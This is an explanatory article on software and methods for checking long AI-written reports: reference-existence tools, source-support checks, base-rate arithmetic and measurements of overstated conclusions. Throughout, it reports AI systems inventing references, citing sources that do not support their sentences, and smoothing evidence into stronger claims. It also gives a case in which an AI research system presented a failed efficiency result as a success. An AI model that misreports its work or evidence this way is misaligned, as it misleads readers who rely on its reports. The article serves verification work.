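# Automated checking of long AI-written documents outside code

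## What it means to check a long document

Automated checking of long documents is the use of software to find errors in texts that are too long for their readers to verify by hand. The texts covered here are written by AI systems and include market reports, legal briefs, financial analyses and research papers. Many are deep research reports, which are long, cited reports that an AI agent writes after running many searches. Others come from ordinary office work. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work on 17 November 2026 and designed it for projects such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Some checking software looks up references in catalogues, some compares a sentence with its source or redoes the arithmetic, and some is a second language model that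 reads the text and gives a verdict. Below, "checker" means any of these, or a person who does the same job by hand.

Delegating long work saves time only if checking the result takes less time than doing the work. An analyst who needs three weeks to write a 60-page report saves most of that time with a system that writes it in an hour, provided she can find out in a day or two whether it is right. If checking also takes three weeks, she must either stop delegating or accept the work on trust. This is true whether the system makes honest mistakes or slants its reports on purpose, because without checking she cannot tell either kind of report from a correct one. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that reading a report is quick, and that most of the time goes into tracing which passage supports which sentence, what evidence the agent ignored and where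 the sources conflict.

### How long the delegated work has become

The usual measure of the length of work that AI can do is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length, or uses estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task is in human working time, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

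In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days. It cautioned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then, so the figure is a floor. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evidence and added that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker where a task calls for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

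People disagree about how much to rely on the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 16 hours into roughly 7 or 37. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

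Naam objects more bluntly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing the benchmark with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. METR's chart shows Mythos Preview completing tasks of about 4 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam estimates that models used inside the two companies reach 80% only on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR's contractors start a task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and an expert who knows it could finish much faster. Naam thinks this explains a factor of perhaps ten at most, and the gaps he finds are larger.

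METR acknowledges a limit that matters more for documents. It designs its tasks so that software can score them, and agents performed substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole. Reports have to be judged as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The length of work that people can hand over to AI has grown quickly, but the result still needs checking.

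### What software has that prose lacks

Programmers test code by running it on an input and comparing the result with the output it ought to give. A wrong output exposes a fault without anyone reading the code. Passing proves less, since the tests may skip the faulty case, but a test takes seconds and anyone can repeat it. A report can't be run, and a false sentence in it looks like the true ones around it until somebody compares it with something outside the text.

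*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the signals people can use to judge whether an AI system's output is right. Formal proofs, which a machine can check completely, rank highest, followed by executable tests, with a model's opinion in the bottom band. The paper, which surveys agents that carry out research, also shows that claims about a system can be hard to check even when its code is open. Of the 24 systems that could be classified, 83% had released their software, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

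Benchmarks for professional prose make up for the lack of tests by setting the requirements in advance. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, each task comes with a detailed brief, and a submission has to meet every requirement. A client who commissions a new report has no such list, because writing down everything a correct report must contain would be much of the work of producing it.

### Six questions

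The running example is an invented 60-page AI-written report on whether a city should subsidise heat pumps in rented homes. It contains 300 factual sentences, 100 references and 150 numbers; the counts are round to keep the arithmetic easy. A claim here means one statement that could be true or false, so a single sentence may contain several.

A checker can put six different questions to this report, and each applies to a different kind of item.

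| Check | Question | Items in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Is the cited work real, and do its details match the reference? | 100 references |
| Support check | Does the cited source say what the sentence attributes to it? | Each cited sentence, paired with its source |
| Truth check | Is the claim true, given all the evidence that anyone can find? | The claims in 300 factual sentences |
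| Number check | Do the numbers follow from the data and arithmetic behind them? | 150 numbers |
| Consistency check | Do the parts of the report agree with one another? | Pairs of statements |
| Completeness check | Is anything missing that would change the reader's conclusion? | The report as a whole |

Suppose the report contains this sentence: "Heat pumps save a rented flat $300 a year (Marsh 2019), or $3.2 million across the city's 8,000 rented flats." A catalogue lists Marsh's 2019 paper with the right title and journal, so the sentence passes the existence check. But Marsh measured savings in detached houses and never mentions flats, so the sentence fails the support check.

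If Marsh did study rented flats and did report a saving of $300, the sentence passes the support check. It may still be false if three larger trials since then have found savings nearer $100. Only a truth check would find those trials, because it looks beyond the cited paper.

If the later trials agree with Marsh and the city's housing register confirms the 8,000 flats, a truth check that searches for evidence will find plenty. But 8,000 times $300 is $2.4 million, not $3.2 million. The wrong total makes the sentence false, so a perfect truth check would catch it. A checker that works by searching probably won't, because nobody has published this total outside the report. The way to test it is to redo the multiplication.

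The sentence passes the number check once the total is corrected. However, page 41 of the same report gives the number of rented flats as 5,000. A consistency check finds the contradiction but can't determine which page is wrong. Once someone has corrected page 41, every statement in the report may be right, but its advice may still be bad. If installing a heat pump costs $9,000 a flat, the whole programme costs $72 million, or thirty years of savings, and the report never mentions this cost. None of the other five checks would find the omission, because there is no sentence for them to examine.

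The questions are in this order only for convenience. A sentence can fail an early check and pass a later one. For example, a language model may state a correct fact but cite an invented reference, so the sentence fails the existence check even though its claim is true. Passing several checks also doesn't mean that a document will pass the rest. Rasheed and colleagues describe a paper by The AI Scientist, an early system that ran its own experiments and wrote them up. The system was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the computation, and the manuscript still presented the result as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Rasheed and colleagues explain that the system's reviewing component checks whether a paper is internally consistent, but not whether the measurements test the stated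 aim.

The six checks also differ in how easily the work divides. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. By that reasoning, looking up 100 references is one short task done 100 times, and comparing cited sentences with their sources is mostly the same kind of work. Finding what the report leaves out does not split up this way, because somebody has to know the subject well enough to notice the gap.

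### Detection rate, false alarms and the base rate

No checker gets every item right. A checker can miss an error, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a correct item. The detection rate is the share of real errors that it flags, so a checker with a 90% detection rate misses one error in ten. The base rate is the share of items that are wrong before checking, and it strongly affects how likely a flagged item is to be wrong.

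Suppose that 30 of the 300 factual sentences in the example report are wrong, a base rate of 10%. A checker has a detection rate of 90% and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct sentences. It flags 27 of the 30 errors and misses 3. It also flags 27 of the 270 correct sentences, so half of the 54 flags the reader receives are false alarms.

If the same checker reads a better report, with 10 wrong sentences and 290 correct ones, it finds 9 of the errors and raises 29 false alarms. Only 9 of its 38 flags are real errors, so about three flags in four waste the reader's time. That time is part of the checking cost, which is the machine cost of running the checks plus the human time spent on whatever they flag or cannot decide. The checker is as accurate as before, but its flags are less useful because the writer made fewer mistakes. For the same reason, a sentence without a flag is more likely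 to be correct.

A single accuracy figure shows none of this. On the better report, a program that never flags anything is correct on 290 of 300 sentences, or 97%, but its detection rate is zero. A program that flags every sentence has a detection rate of 100% and is just as useless, so a checker's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate.

Even a high detection rate on single sentences gives weak assurance about the whole document. If the checker has a 90% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all 30 is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. For the report with 10 errors, it is about 35%. A reader who corrects everything the checker flags will usually still have a report with a mistake in it. How much that matters depends on which sentence is wrong, which can't be inferred from the detection rate.

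To measure a detection rate, testers have to know where the errors are. They can pay experts to look for them, but this is slow, and the testers won't know how many errors the experts missed. Or they can deliberately add mistakes, called injected errors, to a sound document and count how many the checker finds. Injected errors are cheap, and the testers know where every one is, but they may be easier to spot than the mistakes a language model makes by itself. Testers also can't use them to estimate the base rate, because they chose how many errors to add. So even if the detection rate and false alarm rate hold up in practice, a reader can't work out from them alone what share of the flags on her own report will be real.

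## Whether a cited work exists

An existence check compares each entry in a reference list with outside records. Language models sometimes produce references to works that don't exist, usually called hallucinated references, which can have believable authors and titles and name real journals. Software can catch them more easily than most other errors because scholarly catalogues already exist and many works have a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher registers.

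Passing this check shows only that a work with this title and roughly these authors exists, and the writer may never have opened it. Scholarly catalogues leave out most court judgments, so detecting invented court cases requires other databases.

### From a PDF to a verdict

The checker starts by finding the references. Most documents arrive as PDFs, which record where characters sit on a page and often don't mark where one reference ends and the next begins. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool of that name that locates the reference section by rules and rejoins entries split across lines or pages. Mistakes at this stage can outnumber the invented references. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, ran 5,514 references from 50 survey papers about AI through an automatic pipeline and labelled 939 of them phantoms because no record matched. By İlter's own breakdown,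 737 of the 939 cited real papers but were garbled during PDF extraction, and only 48 looked like pure inventions.

Next the checker splits each entry into title, authors, year, journal and so on. HalluCiteChecker uses a trained model that sorts the words into 18 kinds of field, since citation styles vary too much for fixed rules. Other tools use a language model. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the reference checker on the website AtomGPT and warns that its model can split the same entry differently on different runs, which changes the search and sometimes the verdict. A structured reference file makes this step and the previous one unnecessary, so anyone who commissions an AI-written report should ask for one along with the PDF.

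The checker then looks up the title. Crossref holds the records publishers file when they register DOIs, covering more than 140 million works. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex gather records from many sources, and DBLP covers computer science. Abbonato (2026) notes in *CheckIfExist* that none is complete, and that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older works. The tool, also called CheckIfExist, searches Crossref first, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the match is poor or the details differ.

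HalluCiteChecker searches its own copies of DBLP, the ACL Anthology (an archive of computational linguistics papers) and arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, so reviewers can use it without uploading a confidential manuscript. Those three databases hold little on housing or energy policy, so it would flag many valid references in the heat pump report unless the user added another database.

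A language model can wrongly conclude that a cited work is fake because one database lacks it. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 detects faulty references. With a lookup tool, the model caught 99% of them but also flagged 43% of sound references, compared with 13% when it judged from memory in the same round of tests. It tended to call a reference fake as soon as one search returned nothing. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a work only when several databases lack it or a record contradicts the entry, and leaving other doubtful cases to a person.

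AI agents also cite web pages, which scholarly catalogues don't list. A link that fails today may have worked when the agent followed it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates dead links from invented ones using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. An archived copy proves that the page once existed, but a missing copy is weaker evidence that the link was invented, since the archive doesn't hold every page.

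Once the checker has a candidate record, it scores the match. The usual measure for titles is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer title

HalluCiteChecker's threshold for title similarity is 0.9. Suppose Marsh's paper is called "Energy savings from heat pumps in detached houses", which is 49 characters long, and the report cites "Energy savings from heat pumps in terraced houses", which Marsh never wrote. Four edits turn one title into the other, so the similarity is 1 − 4/49, or 0.92, and the invented title passes. A stricter threshold would reject it, but also more real titles that the PDF extraction had slightly garbled.

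Listed authors are a better clue than titles to whether a reference is invented. Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT checker on 100 invented references from papers accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, had found the references and confirmed by hand that they were fake. Many of the fake titles closely resembled real ones, while the listed authors rarely matched. The tool nevertheless gives the title 60% of the weight, the authors 25% and the journal 15%. A perfect title with no matching author or journal therefore scores 60 out of 100, just enough for the label "partial" instead of "likely hallucinated". The tool labelled 66 of the fakes likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. Its detection rate is 94% if a partial match counts as a flag and 66% if it doesn't. The test included no correct references, so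 it didn't measure the false alarm rate.

Some tools send the doubtful cases to a language model with web search. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which the model compares each entry with a record returned by the search, so it never has to rely on memory. This precaution matters most for recent work. In tests by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, working from memory, wrongly flagged 41% of valid references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which were not in its training data. If the model in RefChecker, a free tool, finds a likelier source than the first database match, the tool checks the entry again against that source before giving a verdict (Russinovich, *RefChecker*).

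### How common invented references are

In 2026, The Lancet published an audit by Topaz and colleagues of references in biomedical papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises the method. Topaz and colleagues took about 2.5 million open-access papers and looked up 97.1 million references by DOI or PubMed number. If the record disagreed with the reference, they searched for the cited title in the main databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The method could not check about 28 million other references, which had no identifier. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the true figures are probably higher.

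Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science working papers) and PubMed Central (journal articles in medicine and biology), and counted the ones they couldn't find. Some references failed to match long before ChatGPT, so they treated the earlier failure rate as ordinary error and only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections in 2025, assuming that the trend held until December.

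Their first search left 4.9% of all references unmatched, more than ten times the excess they finally estimated for arXiv, bioRxiv or PubMed Central. Removing non-academic sources and reading the titles again reduced this to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search reduced it further. Their method may also accept an invented work that enough authors have copied, because it counts a work as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only as references in other papers.

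Neither audit can show who or what wrote a particular reference. According to Badalova and Mayr, Topaz and colleagues list language models, paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and deliberate manipulation as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues have indirect evidence for language models. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of hallucinated references rises with the estimated use of AI in abstracts (a correlation of 0.44), and papers with more signs of AI writing contain more hallucinated references. But authors who let AI write their abstracts may also check their references least, which would produce a similar correlation. Still, the timing and the correlation together make language models the most likely main cause.

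Counts of fake citations at AI conferences vary widely between checkers. The 100 fakes GPTZero found at NeurIPS 2025 came from 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers, or about 1%. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) applied RefChecker to the same conference and found at least two likely invented references in roughly one paper in twenty, which would be about 240 papers. GPTZero may have missed most of them, or RefChecker may have flagged some real references as invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe) found about 300 papers with fake citations at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025.

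All these figures come from papers that authors, and often reviewers, had already looked at. A language model's unedited output is much worse. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. A deep research report should do better, because the agent can cite pages it has opened.

### Five checkers on 104 references

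Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on three documents with 104 references. They had checked every reference by hand and judged 33 faulty, either because the title, authors, venue or DOI was wrong or because they couldn't verify the reference. The tools were the three above, Hallucinator, which queries at least eight databases, and HalRef, which looks for agreement among four databases and is designed for papers in the ACL's page layout.

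| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% |

RefChecker missed one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the faulty references. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags didn't help identify faulty references in this test.

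The test is very small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 faulty references. Even if the 71 sound references were a random sample, RefChecker's true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 62%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the sound references come from only three documents, and one badly extracted PDF can produce dozens of false alarms at once. The results are enough to show that all five tools need a person to check their output, but too rough to rank tools with similar scores, such as RefChecker and CheckIfExist.

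The developers provide little evidence against this. Abbonato published CheckIfExist without an accuracy test, as Neralla and colleagues point out. Badalova and Mayr didn't test CiteCheck, but Khajavi and colleagues report that it was 88.9% accurate on 982 real physics references, about 64% of which they had a language model corrupt. Accuracy on such a mixture doesn't show how many sound references the tool would flag in an ordinary report.

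The two accounts of RefChecker seem to conflict. Russinovich and colleagues counted only works that don't exist and entries with badly wrong author lists, ignoring a wrong year or venue, and usually fewer than 1% of references failed. If that was the tool's result for the whole collection, it can't have raised false alarms on half of the sound references. The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted different outputs, since RefChecker reports errors and warnings separately. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports no errors and 19 warnings from the tool on its first 26 references, all for harmless differences such as a preprint that had since appeared in a journal. Badalova and Mayr include warnings among the labels that a person should check by hand, but they don't state whether a warning alone counted as a flag.

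According to Abbonato, studies of human-written papers found at least one inaccuracy in 25% to 54% of references. A tool that flags every discrepancy would therefore flag a quarter or more of the references even in an ordinary paper from before ChatGPT.

### Three invented references in a hundred

Suppose that 3 of the 100 references in the heat pump report are invented and the other 97 are sound. At the rates in Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker would very probably catch all three. It would also wrongly flag about 49 of the sound references (36/71 of 97). The reader would get about 52 flags, of which 3 would be correct.

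In the test itself, 32 of RefChecker's 68 flags were right, or nearly half. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, which was 32% in the test and is 3% here. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

share of flags that are right = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If a checker flags 97% of faulty references (*d* = 0.97) and 51% of sound ones (*f* = 0.51), about two in three of its flags are right when half of the references are faulty. About one in 18 is right when 3% are faulty, and about one in 135 at the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv.

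Even so, RefChecker saves work. If a person needs three minutes to look up a reference, checking all 100 takes five hours, and checking 52 flags takes a little over two and a half. HalluCiteChecker would raise only about 27 false alarms, but it would have a 16% chance of catching all three invented references. A reader who wants to be sure that every cited work exists would do better with RefChecker, despite the extra flags to check.

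The best tools already catch nearly all faulty references, so better matching would mostly reduce false alarms. For half of the flags on the heat pump report to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 3%. Kim and colleagues came close with a two-stage check. Their rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, decides the clear cases, and a language model with lookups checks only the uncertain ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this caught 99% of faulty references and flagged 3.7% of sound ones, or 5.8% on a held-out set. On the heat pump report, that would mean 4 to 6 false alarms and less than half an hour of checking.

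They call this result an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark. The benchmark also supplies references as structured files, so it doesn't test extracting them from a PDF, the step where İlter's pipeline went wrong most often. The false alarm rate would probably be higher on a real PDF.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that the fakes from NeurIPS were wrong in several fields at once. To show readers the likely inventions first, a tool could therefore reserve its strongest flag for entries with no matching title, or with a matching title and the wrong authors, and list a wrong year or venue separately as a correction. People still disagree about which errors make a citation hallucinated, and the choice affects which tool scores best. When Kim and colleagues stopped treating a real work with wrong details as hallucinated,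 bibtex-updater on its own overtook the two-stage version.

### What conferences, publishers and arXiv did

ICLR (2025), another large machine learning conference, announced that it treated hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and would reject such papers without a full review. GPTZero reported 50 confirmed cases after scanning 300 of about 20,000 submissions for 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the conference had hired the company to check future submissions. The organisers' review, ICLR (2026), describes an automatic checker with a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. At least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference, and the organisers rejected those confirmed to contain invented references and let their authors appeal.

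The ACL, the main association for computational linguistics, desk-rejected submissions in which reviewers noticed non-existent references, but in the final checks for its 2026 conference it still found more than 100 accepted papers that cited such references. It issued a statement on desk-rejecting these papers. Badalova and Mayr cite a Nature news report that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv.

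Journal publishers have been more cautious. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles back to their authors if the references are worrying, and usually rejects an article if more than a small proportion of its references are bad. PLOS doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

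It is too early to tell whether any of this has reduced the number of invented references. The data from Zhao and colleagues end in August 2025, and those from Topaz and colleagues end in February 2026, when the rate was still rising. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports invented references in 2.3% of papers at the 2026 SIGCSE computing education conference and describes the problem as small but growing. A useful comparison would need to check papers written after authors knew about the penalties, using the same method as for earlier papers.

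## Whether the cited source says what the document says

A sentence passes a support check if a careful reader of the cited passage would accept the sentence as written, including its scope, date, quantity and degree of certainty. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traces the formal idea to Rashkin and colleagues, who in 2023 defined when a statement can be attributed to an identified source and showed that people can judge this reliably.

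Suppose Marsh's paper contains this passage: "In 60 rented flats, heat pumps saved an average of $300 over the 2018 heating season, although a quarter of the flats saved nothing." The heat pump report could cite the passage in several ways.

| Grade | Sentence in the report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | A 2018 trial in 60 rented flats found average savings of $300. | The passage contains every part. |
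| Partial support | Heat pumps save a rented flat $300 a year. | The amount is right, but the sentence turns one trial's average into a general rule. |
| Contradicted | Every flat in Marsh's trial saved money. | A quarter of them saved nothing. |
| No support | Heat pumps make rented flats quieter. | The passage doesn't mention noise. |
| Not checked | Any of these | The checker couldn't obtain the paper. |

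Tools differ in what they count as support. The tool in *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) labels a sentence "not supported" only if the source contradicts it, and returns "not enough information" when it can't reach a verdict. The checker in *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives full marks only if the source directly supports every material statement and every important qualifier. It gives partial marks if the source supports at least one statement, even if it contradicts the rest, so a sentence with the right amount and the wrong date counts as partly supported.

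How partial support is counted can matter more than the choice of model. Mocan and colleagues tested their tool on a benchmark of biomedical citations that has no grade for partial support. The tool was 72% accurate when they counted its "partially supported" verdicts as support, and 32% accurate when they counted them as "not enough information". People also disagree about the boundaries between grades. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), three experts graded 1,444 citations after several rounds of practice, and their agreement was about 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

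### From sentence to verdict

RefVerifier begins by pairing each sentence with its citation. Fixed rules find the citation markers, and they found 93% of the markers in ten PDF manuscripts. A language model then matches the words in each sentence to their sources, because one sentence may cite Marsh for the savings and the housing register for the number of flats. It also picks out neighbouring sentences that rely on the same source. On eight complete manuscripts, this step was right 86% of the time.

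The tool then looks for a free copy of each cited work. It obtained the full text of 57.6% of 992 references from 23 papers. The rate was 86% in computer science and physics but only 35% in biomedicine. About 93% of the downloaded files matched the cited work, so a few verdicts will be based on the wrong paper.

Next, a model reads the paper, picks out the relevant passages and gives a verdict with an explanation. For 98% of claims checked against an abstract, its top three passages included one that human annotators had marked, but this fell to 68% for claims checked against a full paper. Missing these passages makes the verdicts less accurate. In Mocan and colleagues' test on 100 citations, the model's verdicts were right 73% of the time when it was given the annotated passages and 64% of the time when it used passages the tool found.

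Across all its steps, the tool agreed with a human annotator on 71% of verdicts in the eight manuscripts. The most common disagreement was that the tool rated a claim "partially supported" when the annotator rated it "supported", which happened on 25 of 118 claims. If 200 sentences in the heat pump report cite a source and 170 of them are sound, that rate would produce about 36 false alarms. The eight manuscripts contained few unsupported citations, so the test can't show how many real errors the tool would catch. Only one person did the grading.

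Readers can dismiss a checker's false alarms much faster if it shows the evidence behind its verdict. *RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model the entire source and asks it to copy out, word for word, the passages that support or contradict the sentence being checked. A card shows the sentence, the passage and the reasons for the verdict. The reader can settle most flags by comparing two short texts, and a simple text search can confirm that the passage occurs in the source. After a demonstration, 35 people gave the system 4.15 out of 5 for information quality and trust. These ratings don't measure accuracy, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work.

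A genuine quotation may support only part of the sentence that cites it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical claims that models had backed with verbatim quotes. For most models, the quotes at least partly supported the vast majority of claims, but full support was substantially less common. One kind of failure is the "unsupported addition", where the quote supports some of the statements in a claim but not others that the model added. The language model that graded these claims agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that models can grade support well when the evidence is a short quote.

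*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a checker can look worse than it is when it is given only the beginning of each source. The apparent rate of unsupported citations rises several times over, because the support is often further down. A checker can also look better than it is when it is tested on easy errors. One set to catch 90% of citations paired with an irrelevant passage from the same paper caught only 37% of the unsupported claims that people had labelled.

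### How many citations fail

*Beyond fabrication* describes a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences the engines generated. More recent figures range from below half to well above it.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 130 research questions to 14 models. Their software split each report into sentences, paired them with citations and fetched the cited pages. It then tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations supported the facts. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages will therefore learn little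 about whether the sentences are accurate.

The method probably makes the failure rate look too high. The judge could only pass or fail a sentence, so one unsupported detail could fail the whole sentence. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the writer didn't mean it to cover. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong.

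Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching an agent could do. When the limit rose from two tool calls to 150, the share of citations that passed the test of facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models become worse at matching claims to sources as the material accumulates. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to longer passages between citations, so the software assigns more sentences to sources that were never meant to support them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

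Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, tested four deep research agents on reports about large American companies. One model extracted the claims, and another compared each with the page it cited. They write that 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. Their detailed results for reports modelled on those of one investment research firm show a wider range.

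| Agent | Citation supports the claim | Claim absent from the citation | Citation too general, changeable or inaccessible to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Perplexity | 76% | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Grok | 53% | 34% | 13% |

For every agent except Grok, the share of claims absent from the cited page fits the 10% to 20% range. If the uncheckable citations also count as failures, between 14% and 47% of claims failed. On reports modelled on a second firm's reports, 17% to 59% failed.

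One report claimed that the UK's competition regulator accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024. It cited the regulator's case page, where the timetable shows that the investigation closed on 3 November. The link works, the page is official and the topic is right, so only someone who reads the timetable will find the error. Another report gave the correct price for the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys but cited a press release that never existed. A third gave the correct number of Amazon shares but cited a page that doesn't mention it. These last two claims are true, so a fact check would pass them, but a reader can't confirm either from its citation.

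These agents ran on 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *DealsFlow* (2026) reports a better result for an AI system that screens start-ups for venture capital investors. Two people checked 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found that the sources fully supported 84% of the claims and at least partly supported 93%. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The most common correction, made in 12 of the 29 cases, was to tone down a claim that went further than its source. Another 8 removed or replaced an unsupported claim.

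These figures suggest that a reader of a deep research report should expect at least one cited claim in ten to lack full support. They don't show steady progress since 2023, because the subjects, grading rules and checkers all differ.

### Lost hedges

Overstatement is the hardest failure to catch because every individual citation can look right. Suppose the heat pump report concludes that heat pumps save tenants money, and cites five trials. Three found savings, one found savings only in well-insulated buildings, and one found none. A checker that compares the conclusion with only the first three will pass it.

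*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures "smoothing", in which a report draws a conclusion from several sources that is stronger or broader than they justify together. Its method, SmoothScore, first extracts a report's main conclusions, keeping their original strength and scope. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches every document the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A model then groups the evidence by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or more means the smoothing is severe.

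Seven systems were scored on four sets of research questions. For every system on every set, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more.

| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
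| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Some conclusions left out the conditions under which a result held. Others used words such as "definitively proves" for evidence that was only suggestive. One report described three techniques that each make an AI model cheaper to run and concluded that using them together would keep a very large model fast, but none of the cited evidence covered the combination.

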